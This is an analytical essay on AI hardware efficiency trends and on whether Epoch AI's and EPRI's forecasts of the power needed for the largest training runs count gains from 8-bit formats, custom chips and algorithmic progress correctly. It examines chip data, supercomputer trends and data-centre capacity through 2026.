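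Release dates can change the result as much as the choice of chips. EPRI calculates that the B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, although its inputs (127% more speed for about 43% more power) give closer to 59%. It spreads the 62% gain over the two years between first shipments, in late 2022 and late 2024, and gets 27% a year. Epoch's chip data uses the date Nvidia announced the B200, which puts the two releases only eighteen months apart and raises the rate to 38% a year. With only nine chips in the sample, a few such dates could noticeably change the fitted rate.

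EPRI attributes the difference between 26% and 40% to the samples. It argues that the 26% trend rests on more chips and is statistically firmer, while the 40% trend may better represent the popular, leading chips that AI companies use. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the 26% trend is in FP32 and the 40% trend is in a different number format. Even if both trends had covered the same chips, they would probably have given different rates.

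Trends based on popular chips may also partly reflect developers buying better hardware than they used to. Epoch AI's hardware database includes a chip if developers trained a notable model on it or if its maker clearly built it for machine learning. The early entries include gaming cards such as Nvidia's GeForce GTX 580, from 2010, while the later ones are mostly purpose-built data-centre chips. In Epoch's study of GPU prices, the price-performance of 26 GPUs used in machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, compared with 2.46 years for all 470 GPUs in the study. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Epoch suggested that laboratories might have started spending more on top GPUs, and it considered the slower rate a more reliable measure of the underlying technology.

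Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page with entries from September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40%. I think that rate is plausible for leading chips, though the question about its start date is unresolved. The low end of the estimate's interval, 30%, is close to what Nvidia's flagship chips achieved after 2017.

### Whole supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues' data exclude the jump because they start in 2019, when V100s already supplied most of the computing power in the dataset. Their growth factor of 1.34 a year comes from a trend fitted to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they began operating.

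The power figures here cover the whole site, including cooling. Pilz and colleagues had to estimate power for 85% of the systems in their dataset. They multiplied the chips' thermal design power by 2.03 to account for other hardware, then by an assumed PUE that falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. The falling PUE contributes less than 2% a year to the efficiency trend, which leaves about 32% a year for the chips. That is somewhat more than the 26 to 28% yearly improvement from the V100 to the H100.

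The dates when large systems adopted each chip can explain that difference. By the paper's formula, a 2024 H100 system is about 3.7 times as efficient as a 2019 V100 system, a gain of 30% a year. Compared with a 2020 V100 system, the total gain is almost the same but took only four years, so the annual rate rises to 38%. Efficiency rises in steps as new chips arrive, so the measured trend depends on how many systems use each chip and when those systems started running.

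The fixed multiplier of 2.03 is a weakness, because it rules out any trend in the power that servers and networks use. It also fits some systems badly. Summit, the leading system of early 2019, had 27,648 V100s and needed 13 megawatts, but the formula gives about 20. Based on the 13-megawatt figure, efficiency rose only 2.5-fold between Summit and xAI's Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, or about 16% a year, half the fitted rate. Two systems are much weaker evidence than 57, and Summit was a government machine that may have been unusually efficient. Pilz and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between estimated and reported power. But their systems range from well under a megawatt to hundreds of megawatts, and a high correlation over such a wide range can coexist with large errors for individual systems.

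Pilz and colleagues chose 16-bit arithmetic because counting each system's fastest format would have credited machines from the early 2020s with 8-bit speeds that few developers used for training at the time. Extending that trend would also have assumed that formats keep getting shorter. They acknowledge that their choice misses real gains from lower precision, so their 1.34 figure excludes the gains from the move to 8-bit training.

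Custom accelerators are nearly absent as well. The dataset covers less than 4% of Google's TPUs, by the paper's estimate, and very few of the chips designed by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia's GPUs dominate the dataset, so this trend wouldn't reflect any faster improvement in Google's chips.

Pilz and colleagues also compare their result with traditional supercomputing. The efficiency of the best machines on the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by 64-bit performance, grew by a factor of 1.31 a year from 2013 to 2023, almost as fast as the 1.34 for AI systems. AI training doesn't use 64-bit arithmetic, so AI number formats contributed nothing to the Top500 growth. This fits the view that specialisation raised the level of efficiency more than its rate of growth. The comparison is imperfect because many Top500 machines adopted GPUs during that decade and got a one-time boost of their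 own.

### Trends in operations per dollar

The earlier of Epoch AI's two price studies, like its per-watt trend, misses gains from specialised chips. It covers 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, with no TPUs or other custom accelerators, and measures their speed in FP32. For the 91 GPUs with 16-bit speeds, Epoch found that price-performance in that format doubled every 2.3 years, close to the 2.46 years in FP32, and concluded that the two were probably improving at similar rates. But the 95% interval for the 16-bit doubling time runs from 1.7 to 3.6 years, so the rates could still differ substantially. A 2019 analysis that Epoch cites found a doubling time of 4.4 years in FP32 and only 1.8 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, which combine a multiplication and an addition in one operation. Epoch considered the 1.8-year figure unreliable because it was based on only nine data points.

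Epoch AI's 2026 study uses a more suitable measure, which multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores the same at 8 bits as at 16, because it performs twice as many operations on half as many bits. The measure fully counts the gains from matrix units. A shorter format raises the score only if speed increases by a larger factor than the bits decrease, which seems to be the case for some of Nvidia's recent gains. By this measure, Epoch puts the GB300, a Blackwell-generation GPU, at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, while its 16-bit speed is only about 120 times as high. Since the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, Epoch calculates that it is 37 times as cost-effective. The P100 has no matrix units, so this comparison includes the jump that came with them, which the 49% trend misses because it starts in 2023.

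But prices and buyers' choices also affect the 49%. The H100's performance per dollar rose by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025, because Epoch assumes its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while general prices rose. Epoch also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much. Because Epoch weights each chip by the amount spent on it, a shift in spending from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs would accelerate the trend even if neither company had improved its chips.

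## When is an efficiency gain counted twice, and when is it left out?

A forecaster who knows what a trend line contains can work out which gains to add to it. The efficiency of a training site, in FLOP/s per watt, is the product of four factors:

$$\text{efficiency} = \text{manufacturing} \times \text{chip design} \times \text{number format} \times \text{system overhead}$$

Manufacturing stands for smaller and better transistors, and chip design for matrix units, data reuse and on-chip memory. The number format contributes when developers move to shorter numbers. The last factor is the share of the site's power that reaches the chips, so it rises when cooling and other equipment need less. (Utilisation has its own place in the identity for training compute, so it doesn't appear here.)

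A measured trend already includes the effect of every factor that changed within its sample. Extending the trend assumes those factors will together keep growing at the same rate, so multiplying by one of them again counts it twice. A forecaster leaves a gain out when a factor that stayed constant in the sample is about to change and the forecast doesn't adjust for it.

Suppose that 16-bit efficiency has grown 28% a year, with manufacturing contributing 12% and chip design 14% (1.12 × 1.14 ≈ 1.28). These numbers are close to Nvidia's from the V100 to the H100, though the real split is much less clean. Extending the trend for six years gives a 4.4-fold gain. A forecaster who attributes the 28% to manufacturing alone, then adds 14% a year for AI-specific design, counts design twice and gets a 9.7-fold gain. One who uses only the 12% leaves design out and gets a 2-fold gain. Their power estimates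 for the same training run would differ by a factor of almost five.

The factors also interact, so gains measured separately don't always multiply. For example, an A100 gains no speed from 8-bit floating-point numbers because it has no circuits for them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar problem with improvements to training methods. They tested individual improvements on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Multiplying the results gave a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in the computation needed compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured reduction from all the improvements together was 7.9-fold. Hardware gains taken from different datasheets may not multiply either.

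### Chip gains and extrapolated compute

Epoch AI estimates that faster chips account for a little over a quarter of past growth in training compute, on a logarithmic scale. A forecast that extends this growth already includes the chips' contribution of 1.41 times a year, so multiplying by it again would inflate a six-year forecast about eightfold.

Epoch's data also show no sign of a missing hardware gain that would justify raising a compute forecast. For the models with complete data, the product of chip speed, number of chips and training time grew by a factor of 4.27 a year. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.17 a year, and the difference was not statistically significant.

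A forecaster who expects chips to improve faster than before should replace the old rate with the new one. If chip speed grew 1.6 times a year instead of 1.41, compute would grow about 4.7 times a year instead of 4.17, if nothing else changed. Epoch gets the 1.6 rate when its data start in 2017 instead of 2018. Nvidia's first matrix units arrived in 2017, so that rate may include part of a one-time jump.

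Dividing extrapolated compute by chip efficiency is correct, even though efficiency helped to produce the growth in compute. The division converts operations into watts. EPRI gives an example with compute growing 4 times a year, training time 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times:

$$\frac{4}{1.26 \times 1.4} \approx 2.27$$

The power needed for the largest runs should then grow about 2.27 times a year, and EPRI reports measured growth of 2.2 times a year from 2018 to 2025. This comparison can reveal large errors but not small ones. An extra 10% a year in the divisor would give 2.06, which is also close to the measured rate.

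A forecaster can't use the formula to predict how developers will respond to better chips. EPRI warns that a breakthrough in efficiency might lead them to train larger models instead of using less power. In that case, it would be right to include the gain in both the compute forecast and the divisor.

### Custom chips and the average fleet

Adding a bonus for custom chips risks counting their gains twice when the trend already covers them. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware sample includes Google's TPUs, for instance, so any unusually fast improvement in TPUs already affects the slope.

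Even if the sample leaves out TPUs, a constant efficiency advantage for custom chips doesn't justify a higher growth rate. If custom chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt as GPUs every year, both kinds of chip improve at the same rate. Average efficiency grows faster than that only while custom chips' share of the fleet is growing.

Let *s* be the share of the fleet's power that goes to custom chips, and set the efficiency of GPUs to 1 in each year. The fleet's average efficiency relative to GPUs is then

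$$(1-s) \times 1 + s \times 1.5 = 1 + 0.5s$$

If the share rises from 20% to 50% in five years, this average rises from 1.10 to 1.25, a gain of 13.6% in total or about 2.6% a year. Combined with a GPU trend of 28% a year, that gives growth of a little over 31% a year. Multiplying the fifth-year forecast by the full 1.5 would make it about a third too high, because the fleet already had some custom chips at the start and still uses half its power for GPUs at the end.

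With a twofold advantage, close to what Google measured for TPU v4 over the A100, the same shift would add 4.6% a year. Even replacing every remaining GPU within the five years, at the original advantage of 1.5, would add only 6.4% a year, and the extra growth would then stop. (These shares are shares of power. If 20% and 50% were shares of computing capacity instead, the original example would give 2.3% a year, because efficient chips use less power for the same capacity.)

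Whether to add the 2.6% depends on how the trend weights its chips. A sample that counts each chip model once doesn't account for the quantities companies bought, so it can miss the shift in which chips they buy. Epoch's trend in chip sales weights each chip by spending, so it already includes that shift.

The average is the right figure for the industry's total power use, but a single training run usually relies on one kind of chip. A developer that moves its largest run from GPUs to custom chips gets the full factor of 1.5 as a single one-time gain. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind already trains mostly on TPUs, so it has no such gain left to make.

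The growth rate would change for longer if custom chips kept improving faster than GPUs. The evidence for this faster improvement is thin, and a forecaster who makes that assumption should give custom chips their own growth rate instead of a fixed bonus.

### Shorter number formats

A trend measured at 16 bits throughout leaves out the doubling in peak speed from 8-bit numbers, so a forecaster who expects developers to adopt them can reasonably add a factor of 2, or about 12% a year over six years.

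Adding the same bonus is a mistake if the trend was measured with each chip using its fastest format. Suppose that efficiency at a fixed format grows 28% a year, and that the sample covers ten years in which developers halved the number of bits once. Measured efficiency then grows about 37% a year. The table compares three ways of projecting it six years ahead.

| Projection | Gain over six years |
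|---|---|
| Fixed-format trend, plus one doubling for 8-bit numbers | 8.8 |
| Mixed-format trend alone | 6.7 |
| Mixed-format trend, plus one doubling for 8-bit numbers | 13.3 |

The last calculation overstates efficiency by about half compared with the first, so it would understate the power needed by about a third. Using the mixed-format trend alone comes closer, but it relies on formats continuing to get shorter at the old pace.

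The bonus also depends on where the forecast starts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 16-bit numbers, so a forecast based on that run can still add the doubling from switching to 8-bit. Epoch AI cites Inflection-2 as an earlier model that already used 8-bit training, so a forecast starting from it would have no 16-to-8-bit gain left to add.

Doubling is also the upper limit, because developers keep some calculations in longer formats. If 8-bit numbers doubled the speed of work that took up 80% of a 16-bit run's time, the whole run would be 1.67 times as fast.

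Trends in 32-bit arithmetic speed leave out the gain from moving to 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which Epoch AI found raised peak speed by an average factor of 8. That is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate. A forecast made before the move, using only the 32-bit trend, would have missed the entire gain.

Today, the omission matters mainly if someone also takes the starting level from 32-bit data. The H100's 32-bit efficiency is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit matrix efficiency, so using it would overstate the power needed for a 16-bit run by a factor of about 15. If the starting level is correct, using the 32-bit growth rate matters much less. Over six years, efficiency grows fourfold at 26% a year and 4.4-fold at 28%. Applying Epoch's factor of 8 to correct this forecast would cause a much larger error, because developers made that switch years ago and the starting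 level already includes it.

### The border with algorithmic progress

Better training methods can look like better hardware because both reduce the chips and power a model needs. The usual way to separate them is to count operations. Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given performance, while hardware progress reduces the cost or energy of each operation.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) separated algorithmic gains from hardware gains. They found that training a network to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019. Over the same period, Moore's law would have given an 11-fold hardware gain, and they noted that the two gains multiply. Multiplying them doesn't count anything twice, but the 11-fold figure leaves out the gain from the matrix units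 that Nvidia introduced during the period.

An example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates algorithmic gains from hardware gains. It uses growth rates of 3 times a year for algorithmic efficiency and 1.3 times a year for operations per dollar. A training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would then need about 1,000 in 2024. Only the algorithmic rate applies here, because the chip is an H100 in both years. The hardware rate would also apply if the calculation were in dollars. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly separates the two by defining software efficiency as "effective" operations per physical operation.

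Epoch's studies of algorithmic progress count operations too. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly the computation needed for a given prediction accuracy had fallen. Their answer was by half about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They approximated training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the values that a model learns) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Neither number changes when a developer buys faster chips or switches to 8-bit arithmetic, so those gains stay out of the algorithmic trend. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also defined compute as the number of operations performed. They excluded later re-implementations of old models, partly because these might benefit from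 newer software libraries.

Software written to suit the hardware is harder to classify. FlashAttention computes the "attention" step of a language model while moving less data to and from slow memory. Ho and colleagues list it among algorithmic improvements, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that it saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. The formula 6ND therefore doesn't capture the speed-up, which should be counted as a gain in utilisation. Part of the benefit can still appear in the algorithmic trend, because faster attention lets developers train on longer passages, which improves predictions. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly benefit of longer passages is 10 to 60% of the benefit from all algorithmic progress.

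| Change | Operations needed | Peak FLOP/s | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training data | Fewer | Same | Same |
| FlashAttention | Same | Same | Higher |
| Communicating while computing | Same | Same | Higher |
| 8-bit training | Same, if accuracy holds | Twice the 16-bit peak | Often lower, as a share of the 8-bit peak |

Forecasts that hold utilisation fixed leave out the gains in the middle two rows. Epoch AI found that utilisation had grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but it had estimates for only 22 models and omitted the trend from its main breakdown. Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%. At that growth rate, it would rise from 40% to 71% in six years and pass 100% within ten.

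### DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit training

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly in FP8. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits the low cost of the run to the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which places the same gain in all three categories.

Nvidia's chips supported FP8 long before DeepSeek used it, but DeepSeek had to change its training method to make FP8 work. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention, in higher-precision formats. It gave small blocks of numbers their own scaling factors, so that a few large values wouldn't reduce the precision of the rest. It also regularly moved running totals from the matrix units to the GPU's ordinary circuits, which added them up in FP32. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the matrix units in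 Nvidia's H100-generation chips add up FP8 results with limited precision, which can make training large models unstable.

The FP8 speed on chip datasheets was available years before developers could rely on it. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's need for custom software as a sign that earlier FP8 methods weren't economically viable. It also argues that new methods need careful testing before anyone treats them as equivalent to 16-bit training. DeepSeek tested its method on two smaller models, and *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, reports a relative error below 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

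Ho and colleagues estimate that a language model's prediction error falls roughly with the twentieth root of compute. If the 0.25% higher error carried over to larger models, making up for it would take about 5% more compute, which is small compared with a potential doubling of speed. A forecaster would count that 5% as a loss of algorithmic efficiency and the faster arithmetic as a hardware gain.

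DeepSeek's published figures make it possible to check how much of the hardware gain is visible. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its main training stage covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours, which gives

$$\frac{6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12})}{2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s per GPU}$$

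DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak 16-bit and 8-bit speeds but slower links between chips. The run therefore achieved 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Either peak gives the right amount of compute when paired with its own utilisation figure. Combining the 8-bit peak with the 40% utilisation typical of 16-bit runs would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.3. This error is easy to make because EPRI discusses number formats under the heading of utilisation.

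EPRI notes that DeepSeek-V3 matches or beats Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks. Meta trained Llama on 16,000 GPUs for 72 days, or 27.6 million GPU-hours, about 10.4 times as many as DeepSeek's main training stage used. But Llama also took about 11.6 times as many operations, so each of DeepSeek's GPUs averaged about 10% fewer operations per second than each of Meta's, despite the shorter format. On this accounting, the whole saving in GPU time came from needing fewer operations, which is algorithmic progress.

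FP8 may still have helped a great deal. DeepSeek's model design requires more communication between chips, the H800's links are slower, and 6ND leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention. The same model might have run much more slowly in 16 bits. But the tenfold saving isn't evidence of a gain from FP8, and a forecaster who counts it as an algorithmic gain shouldn't count it again as a gain in hardware efficiency.

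### When algorithmic gains depend on compute

Counting operations separates growth in compute from algorithmic progress only if that progress doesn't depend on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of it does. They found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. This is a long extrapolation, because the models they tested had fewer than 30 million parameters.

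If they are right, part of the measured algorithmic trend comes from growing compute, and so partly from better chips. Slower improvement in chip efficiency would then reduce both the number of operations that developers can afford and the measured benefit of their algorithms. A forecast that lowers its rate of hardware improvement but still multiplies by 3 a year for algorithms would understate the slowdown.

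## Do forecasts of training power count these gains correctly?

Forecasts of training power mostly count these gains correctly. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, which puts the largest training run of 2030 at about 6 GW, adds the saving from 8-bit training to an efficiency trend that almost certainly excludes it. EPRI's 2025 forecast of 4 to 16 GW is harder to defend because its basic efficiency rate averages two trends that measure different things. The average is still plausible, although one of the trends may include the one-time jump from matrix units.

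The two forecasts aren't independent, because Epoch prepared EPRI's white paper under contract. The table converts Epoch's totals into yearly growth factors so that readers can compare the inputs.

| Input | Epoch AI, 2024 | EPRI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting power | 27 MW (Llama 3.1) | about 80 MW (trend line, start of 2025) |
| Training compute | 4.1 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) |
| Efficiency, same number format | 1.28 | 1.33 |
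| Efficiency, with the move to 8-bit | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Training time | 1.20 | 1.10–1.20 |
| Power of the largest run | about 2.4 | 2.6 (2.2–2.9) |
| Largest run in 2030 | 6 GW | 4–16 GW |

Both forecasts assume nearly the same progress in chips: Epoch's comes to 44% a year, and the middle of EPRI's range is 42%. EPRI's central estimate is higher mainly because it starts from about twice the level that Epoch's path implies for the start of 2025. EPRI also expects training runs to lengthen more slowly.

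### Epoch's factors of 4 and 2

Epoch divides the growth in compute by 4 for better hardware, by 2 for 8-bit numbers and by 3 for longer runs. The first two factors would count some gains twice if the hardware trend already included gains from shorter number formats. In its notes, Epoch says only that the hardware trend of 1.28 times a year comes from an expansion of its earlier research on hardware efficiency, which measured 32-bit arithmetic.

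The expanded trend probably does too. It starts in 2010, seven years before the first chip with a 16-bit matrix speed in Epoch's data, so it can't use that format throughout. If Epoch had switched from 32-bit to 16-bit matrix arithmetic partway, the trend would have picked up a jump of about 8 times. Spread over 14 years, that would have raised the old rate of 1.26 to

$$1.26 \times 8^{1/14} \approx 1.46$$

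Epoch's 1.28 is nowhere near that. It is within the 23–29% interval of the original 32-bit study.

A trend in 32-bit performance excludes gains from shorter number formats, so adding a factor of 2 for those gains doesn't count them twice. The starting point is also right, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 16-bit numbers and the doubling from a shorter format was still available.

A 32-bit trend leaves out any improvement in matrix units beyond that of a chip's ordinary circuits. This omission happened to make little difference between the V100 and the H100. Nvidia's 16-bit matrix efficiency rose by 26–28% a year over that period, so Epoch's rate was about right even though it was based on the wrong kind of arithmetic. The two measures diverged with the B200, which is less efficient than the H100 in 32-bit arithmetic but more efficient in 16-bit matrix arithmetic.

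Epoch also deliberately left out some possible savings. It notes that researchers have demonstrated 4-bit training but conservatively assumes that it won't be useful in practice. Another full doubling of efficiency would cut the estimate to about 3 GW. Epoch also uses Nvidia's chips as the baseline, because they are far more widely used and better documented than Google's TPUs.

The forecast holds the power overhead fixed at about 2.4 watts for the whole site per watt of rated chip power. Later evidence supports that choice. Epoch AI used a factor of 2.5 to estimate AI's worldwide power capacity, and reported in December 2025 that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, which also implies a factor of about 2.5.

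Epoch uses the same efficiency factors to calculate how large a training run a given power supply could support. Assuming 8-bit training on hardware 4 times as efficient as the H100, it calculates that a 5 GW campus could perform about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 2 × 10²⁹ in a little over 300. With 16-bit training, the larger run would take more than 600 days, well beyond the one-year limit that Epoch considers realistic. Overestimating efficiency therefore makes the compute trend look easier to sustain in both calculations, because it lowers the estimated power a run needs and raises the estimated compute a power supply can support.

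### Averaging 26% and 40%

EPRI uses 33%, the midpoint between the 26% trend for AI chips in general and the 40% trend for leading chips. Averaging makes sense if the two trends are noisy estimates of the same quantity, but then the more precise estimate should get more weight. The interval is 23–29% for the 26% trend and 30–60% for the 40% trend, so weighting each by its precision would give about 27%.

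The trends use different number formats and their intervals don't overlap, which suggests that they measure different quantities. If they do, the midpoint isn't the growth rate of any one group of chips in any one format, and a forecaster should choose the trend that matches the forecast. For the largest models, which developers train on leading chips using matrix units, that would be the 40% trend, provided its sample doesn't include the one-time jump.

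The 33% average is nonetheless reasonable, because it is close to the 34% annual efficiency growth that Pilz and colleagues found for whole supercomputers using 16-bit arithmetic. EPRI could have used that rate directly. Over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 3.2 at 26% a year, 4.2 at 33% and 5.4 at 40%, so using either component instead of the average would change the power estimate by roughly 30%.

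EPRI defends its 26–40% range with data on newer chips. The B200's gain over the H100 was 27% a year, near the bottom of the range, while TPU v6's gain over TPU v5e works out at about 60% a year, well above the top. EPRI itself concludes that data on the newest hardware don't support one rate over the other.

It also cites Koomey's law, the observation that the energy efficiency of computers has grown exponentially since the 1950s, by about 55% a year until 2000 and about 30% a year since. This long record makes a sudden stop unlikely, but it covers computing in general, so it doesn't show how much AI-specific design adds.

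Past training runs can't settle it either. Compute grew 4.2 times a year and power 2.2 times, so longer runs and better efficiency together saved a factor of about 1.9 a year. EPRI gives two growth rates for training time, 26% a year for notable models since 2010 and about 50% for frontier models since 2018. Depending on which one applies, the efficiency growth needed to explain the data is

$$\frac{4.2}{2.2 \times 1.26} \approx 1.52 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{4.2}{2.2 \times 1.50} \approx 1.27$$

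The historical data are therefore compatible with almost any rate that EPRI considers. (The efficiency in this calculation also absorbs changes in utilisation and number format.)

Comparing xAI's Grok 3 with GPT-4, released two years earlier, has the same limitation. EPRI estimates that Grok 3 used about 20 times as much compute and about 7 times as much power. Changes in efficiency and training time together reduced the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of about 2.9, or 1.7 a year. EPRI's central assumptions for the future imply a combined factor of about 1.6 a year, which is slightly cautious by comparison.

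EPRI uses two different rates of efficiency gain in the same paper. Its training forecast assumes 33% a year, but its projection for the whole AI industry assumes 40%. That projection divides the growth in installed Nvidia computing power, 2.3 times a year, by an efficiency gain of 1.4. Starting from 10 GW in 2025, this gives 120 GW worldwide in 2030. The 33% rate would give about 155 GW.

The 10 GW starting level now looks like a bigger problem, because Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that AI data centres had reached about 30 GW of capacity by the end of 2025.

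### Adding the 8-bit step

For its faster scenario, EPRI assumes that developers move to 8-bit training within five years and that this doubles efficiency:

$$1.33 \times 2^{1/5} \approx 1.53$$

EPRI gives the result as 52%. The total gain over five years is about 8 times, compared with about 4 times without the change of format.

EPRI can safely add the doubling to the 26% trend, which is in 32-bit arithmetic. It can also add it to the 40% trend if Epoch measured every chip in that sample at 16 bits on its matrix units. Adding it is more doubtful if the sample starts in 2016, before matrix units arrived, because the trend would then include the one-time gain from introducing them. EPRI would be projecting that gain forward as if it were steady progress and adding a new one-time gain to it, although it would not be counting any single improvement twice.

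The possible error is limited because the 40% trend makes up only half of the average. If leading chips improve at 27% a year, as the B200 did, using 33% overstates their efficiency after five years by about a quarter. The forecast depends more on whether developers get the full doubling from 8-bit training.

EPRI doubts that they will, warning that lower precision could make training less effective or reduce utilisation. Its central estimate falls halfway between the 33% and 52% scenarios, which amounts to crediting 8-bit training with a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. This is in effect a discount, though EPRI doesn't describe it as one, and it is sensible because the gain is uncertain.

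The starting level also fits most developers, since EPRI says developers trained most recent models in 16-bit precision. DeepSeek and Nvidia had already trained models at least partly in 8-bit, so they had less to gain from lower precision.

In an appendix, EPRI keeps the formats consistent. It takes the growth in 16-bit performance of the largest AI supercomputers, 2.5 times a year, and divides it by 1.33, explicitly leaving out gains from changing formats. This gives power growth of 1.88 times a year. The 1.33 divisor is right because the performance figure counts only 16-bit operations. Dividing by 1.52 would have given power growth of 1.64 times a year.

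EPRI compares the 1.88 with growth of 1.95 times a year in the supercomputers' power capacity. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pilz and colleagues calculated most of those power figures from the chips' ratings, so both numbers depend on the same specifications.

### What the range of 4 to 16 GW covers

EPRI gets its range from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the inputs and records how the results vary. The central estimate is easy to reproduce from the midpoints:

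$$\frac{4.2}{1.42 \times 1.15} \approx 2.57$$

The published range of 2.2 to 2.9 also comes out almost exactly if all three input ranges are 90% intervals. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviations are then 0.094 for compute, 0.041 for efficiency and 0.026 for training time, and they combine to

$$\sqrt{0.094^2 + 0.041^2 + 0.026^2} \approx 0.105$$

In this reconstruction, compute accounts for about 80% of the variance and efficiency for only about 15%. Uncertainty about chip efficiency therefore explains little of the width of EPRI's range.

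That is partly because the simulation seems to allow too little doubt about efficiency gains. EPRI describes 33% and 52% as reference scenarios and says they aren't bounds, but using them as the ends of a 90% interval nearly makes them so. Efficiency growth of 27% a year or less would then have a probability well under 1%, even though EPRI calculates 27% for the B200. Slow chip progress combined with a failure of 8-bit training is unlikely, but more likely than that.

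The starting level affects the result more than any of this. EPRI mentions a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, but its forecast of 4 to 16 GW matches growth from the 80 MW on its trend line. Grok 3 used a cluster with a capacity of about 150 MW. Starting from there, the same growth rates would give 8 to 31 GW in 2030. EPRI has good reason to use a trend line, because a single exceptional run is a poor basis for a forecast, but exceptional runs matter to whoever has to supply power to the largest one.

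### Extrapolating power directly

EPRI also offers a forecast that needs no efficiency rate. EPRI estimates the power used to train models that ranked in the top five by training compute and have enough published information about their hardware. It then fits a trend line to those estimates, raises the line to represent the largest runs instead of the average, and extends it. Power grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from 2018 to 2025. Continuing at that rate gives about 4 GW in 2030, the bottom of the main forecast's range.

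As with extrapolated compute, this method can't count a chip gain twice, because the trend already includes past gains. But the forecaster can't adjust for a change in any one factor. EPRI's main forecast is higher than the direct one mostly because EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly than before, which the direct method can't take into account. Epoch AI says it published both because limits on training time might lead developers to build larger clusters faster, as the main forecast assumes, or might instead slow the growth of compute.

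One-time gains also affect forecasts that extrapolate power directly, though the effect is harder to see. Over the past 15 years, training power for models in the top ten by compute grew 2.1 times a year. Developers meanwhile moved from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units, which made chips about 8 times faster, or 15% a year averaged over the period. Had compute grown just as fast without that gain, power would have grown about 2.4 times a year. Extrapolating the 2.1 rate therefore assumes another gain of similar size, but the move to 8-bit offers a factor of 2 at best.

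Estimates of power growth also depend on which systems are sampled. Epoch AI notes that the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer grew only about 1.6 times a year, from Summit's 13 MW in January 2019 to 280 MW by 2025. EPRI warns that some systems in this dataset mainly served scientific research, so their power growth may not match that of commercial training runs.

### What data centres have done since

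No developer has published the power use of a newer record-setting training run, so the best available comparison is with the data centres where such runs could take place. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This growth of 2.3 times a year falls between EPRI's direct trend of 2.2 and its central forecast of 2.6.

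| Date | Largest site | Capacity for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | xAI Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | xAI Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |

The data aren't precise enough to show which of EPRI's growth rates is better. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its capacity estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error that large in the estimate for just the first or last site could change a growth rate calculated from the two by close to 20%, which is more than the difference between 2.2 and 2.6.

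A site's capacity can also differ from the power used by one training run. xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1, which came online in September 2024 with 139 MW. Google's Papillion site was already much larger by then. Several companies can also share a site, and Epoch lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and xAI as users of Colossus 2. A run can also spread across more than one site, as Google's Gemini training did.

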